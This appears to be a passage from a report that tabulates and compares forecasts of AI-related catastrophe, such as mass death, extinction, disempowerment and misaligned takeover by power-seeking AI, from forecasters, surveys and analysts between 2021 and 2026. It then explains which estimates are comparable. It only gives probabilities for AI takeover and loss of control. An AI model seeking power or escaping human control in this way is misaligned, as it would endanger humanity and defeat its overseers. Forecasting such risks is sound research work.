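| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Cutoff | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Mass death | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
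| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | Mass death | 2100 | None | 12% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Mass death | 2100 | None | 5% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Mass death | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | Mass death | 2100 | None | 12.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | 3% |
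| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 1% |
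| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned takeover | 2100 | No catastrophe before APS systems | 25% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Future Fund | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI | None | AGI by 2070 | 15% |

The four unconditional estimates of mass death are comparable, apart from small differences in wording and the years between them. The two estimates that fewer than 5,000 people will be left are also comparable. The AI researchers' three answers can be compared because they differ only in the deadline or survey year. Carlsmith and the Good Judgment superforecasters judged the same claim with the same cutoff, so the fivefold difference between their estimates is a real disagreement.

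Samotsvety's 38% and the Future Fund's 15% are nearly comparable. Both are conditional on AGI by 2070, with no deadline for the catastrophe. Samotsvety counted every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, while the fund counted only those caused by losing control of it, but Lifland's calculation suggests that takeover accounts for most of Samotsvety's figure. The fund's narrower definition therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

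Samotsvety's 25% by 2100 and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 can be roughly compared once the cutoffs match. In the constant-rate illustration, Carlsmith's estimate rises to 6.4% by 2100. Samotsvety's estimate is then about four times Carlsmith's instead of five, so most of the gap comes from different views of the danger or of the timelines.

By coincidence, Carlsmith, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the 2026 expert panel all gave 5% for different outcomes and periods. Carlsmith's estimate was for an existential catastrophe by 2070, the researchers' was for extinction or disempowerment at any time or within a century, and the panel's was for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100.
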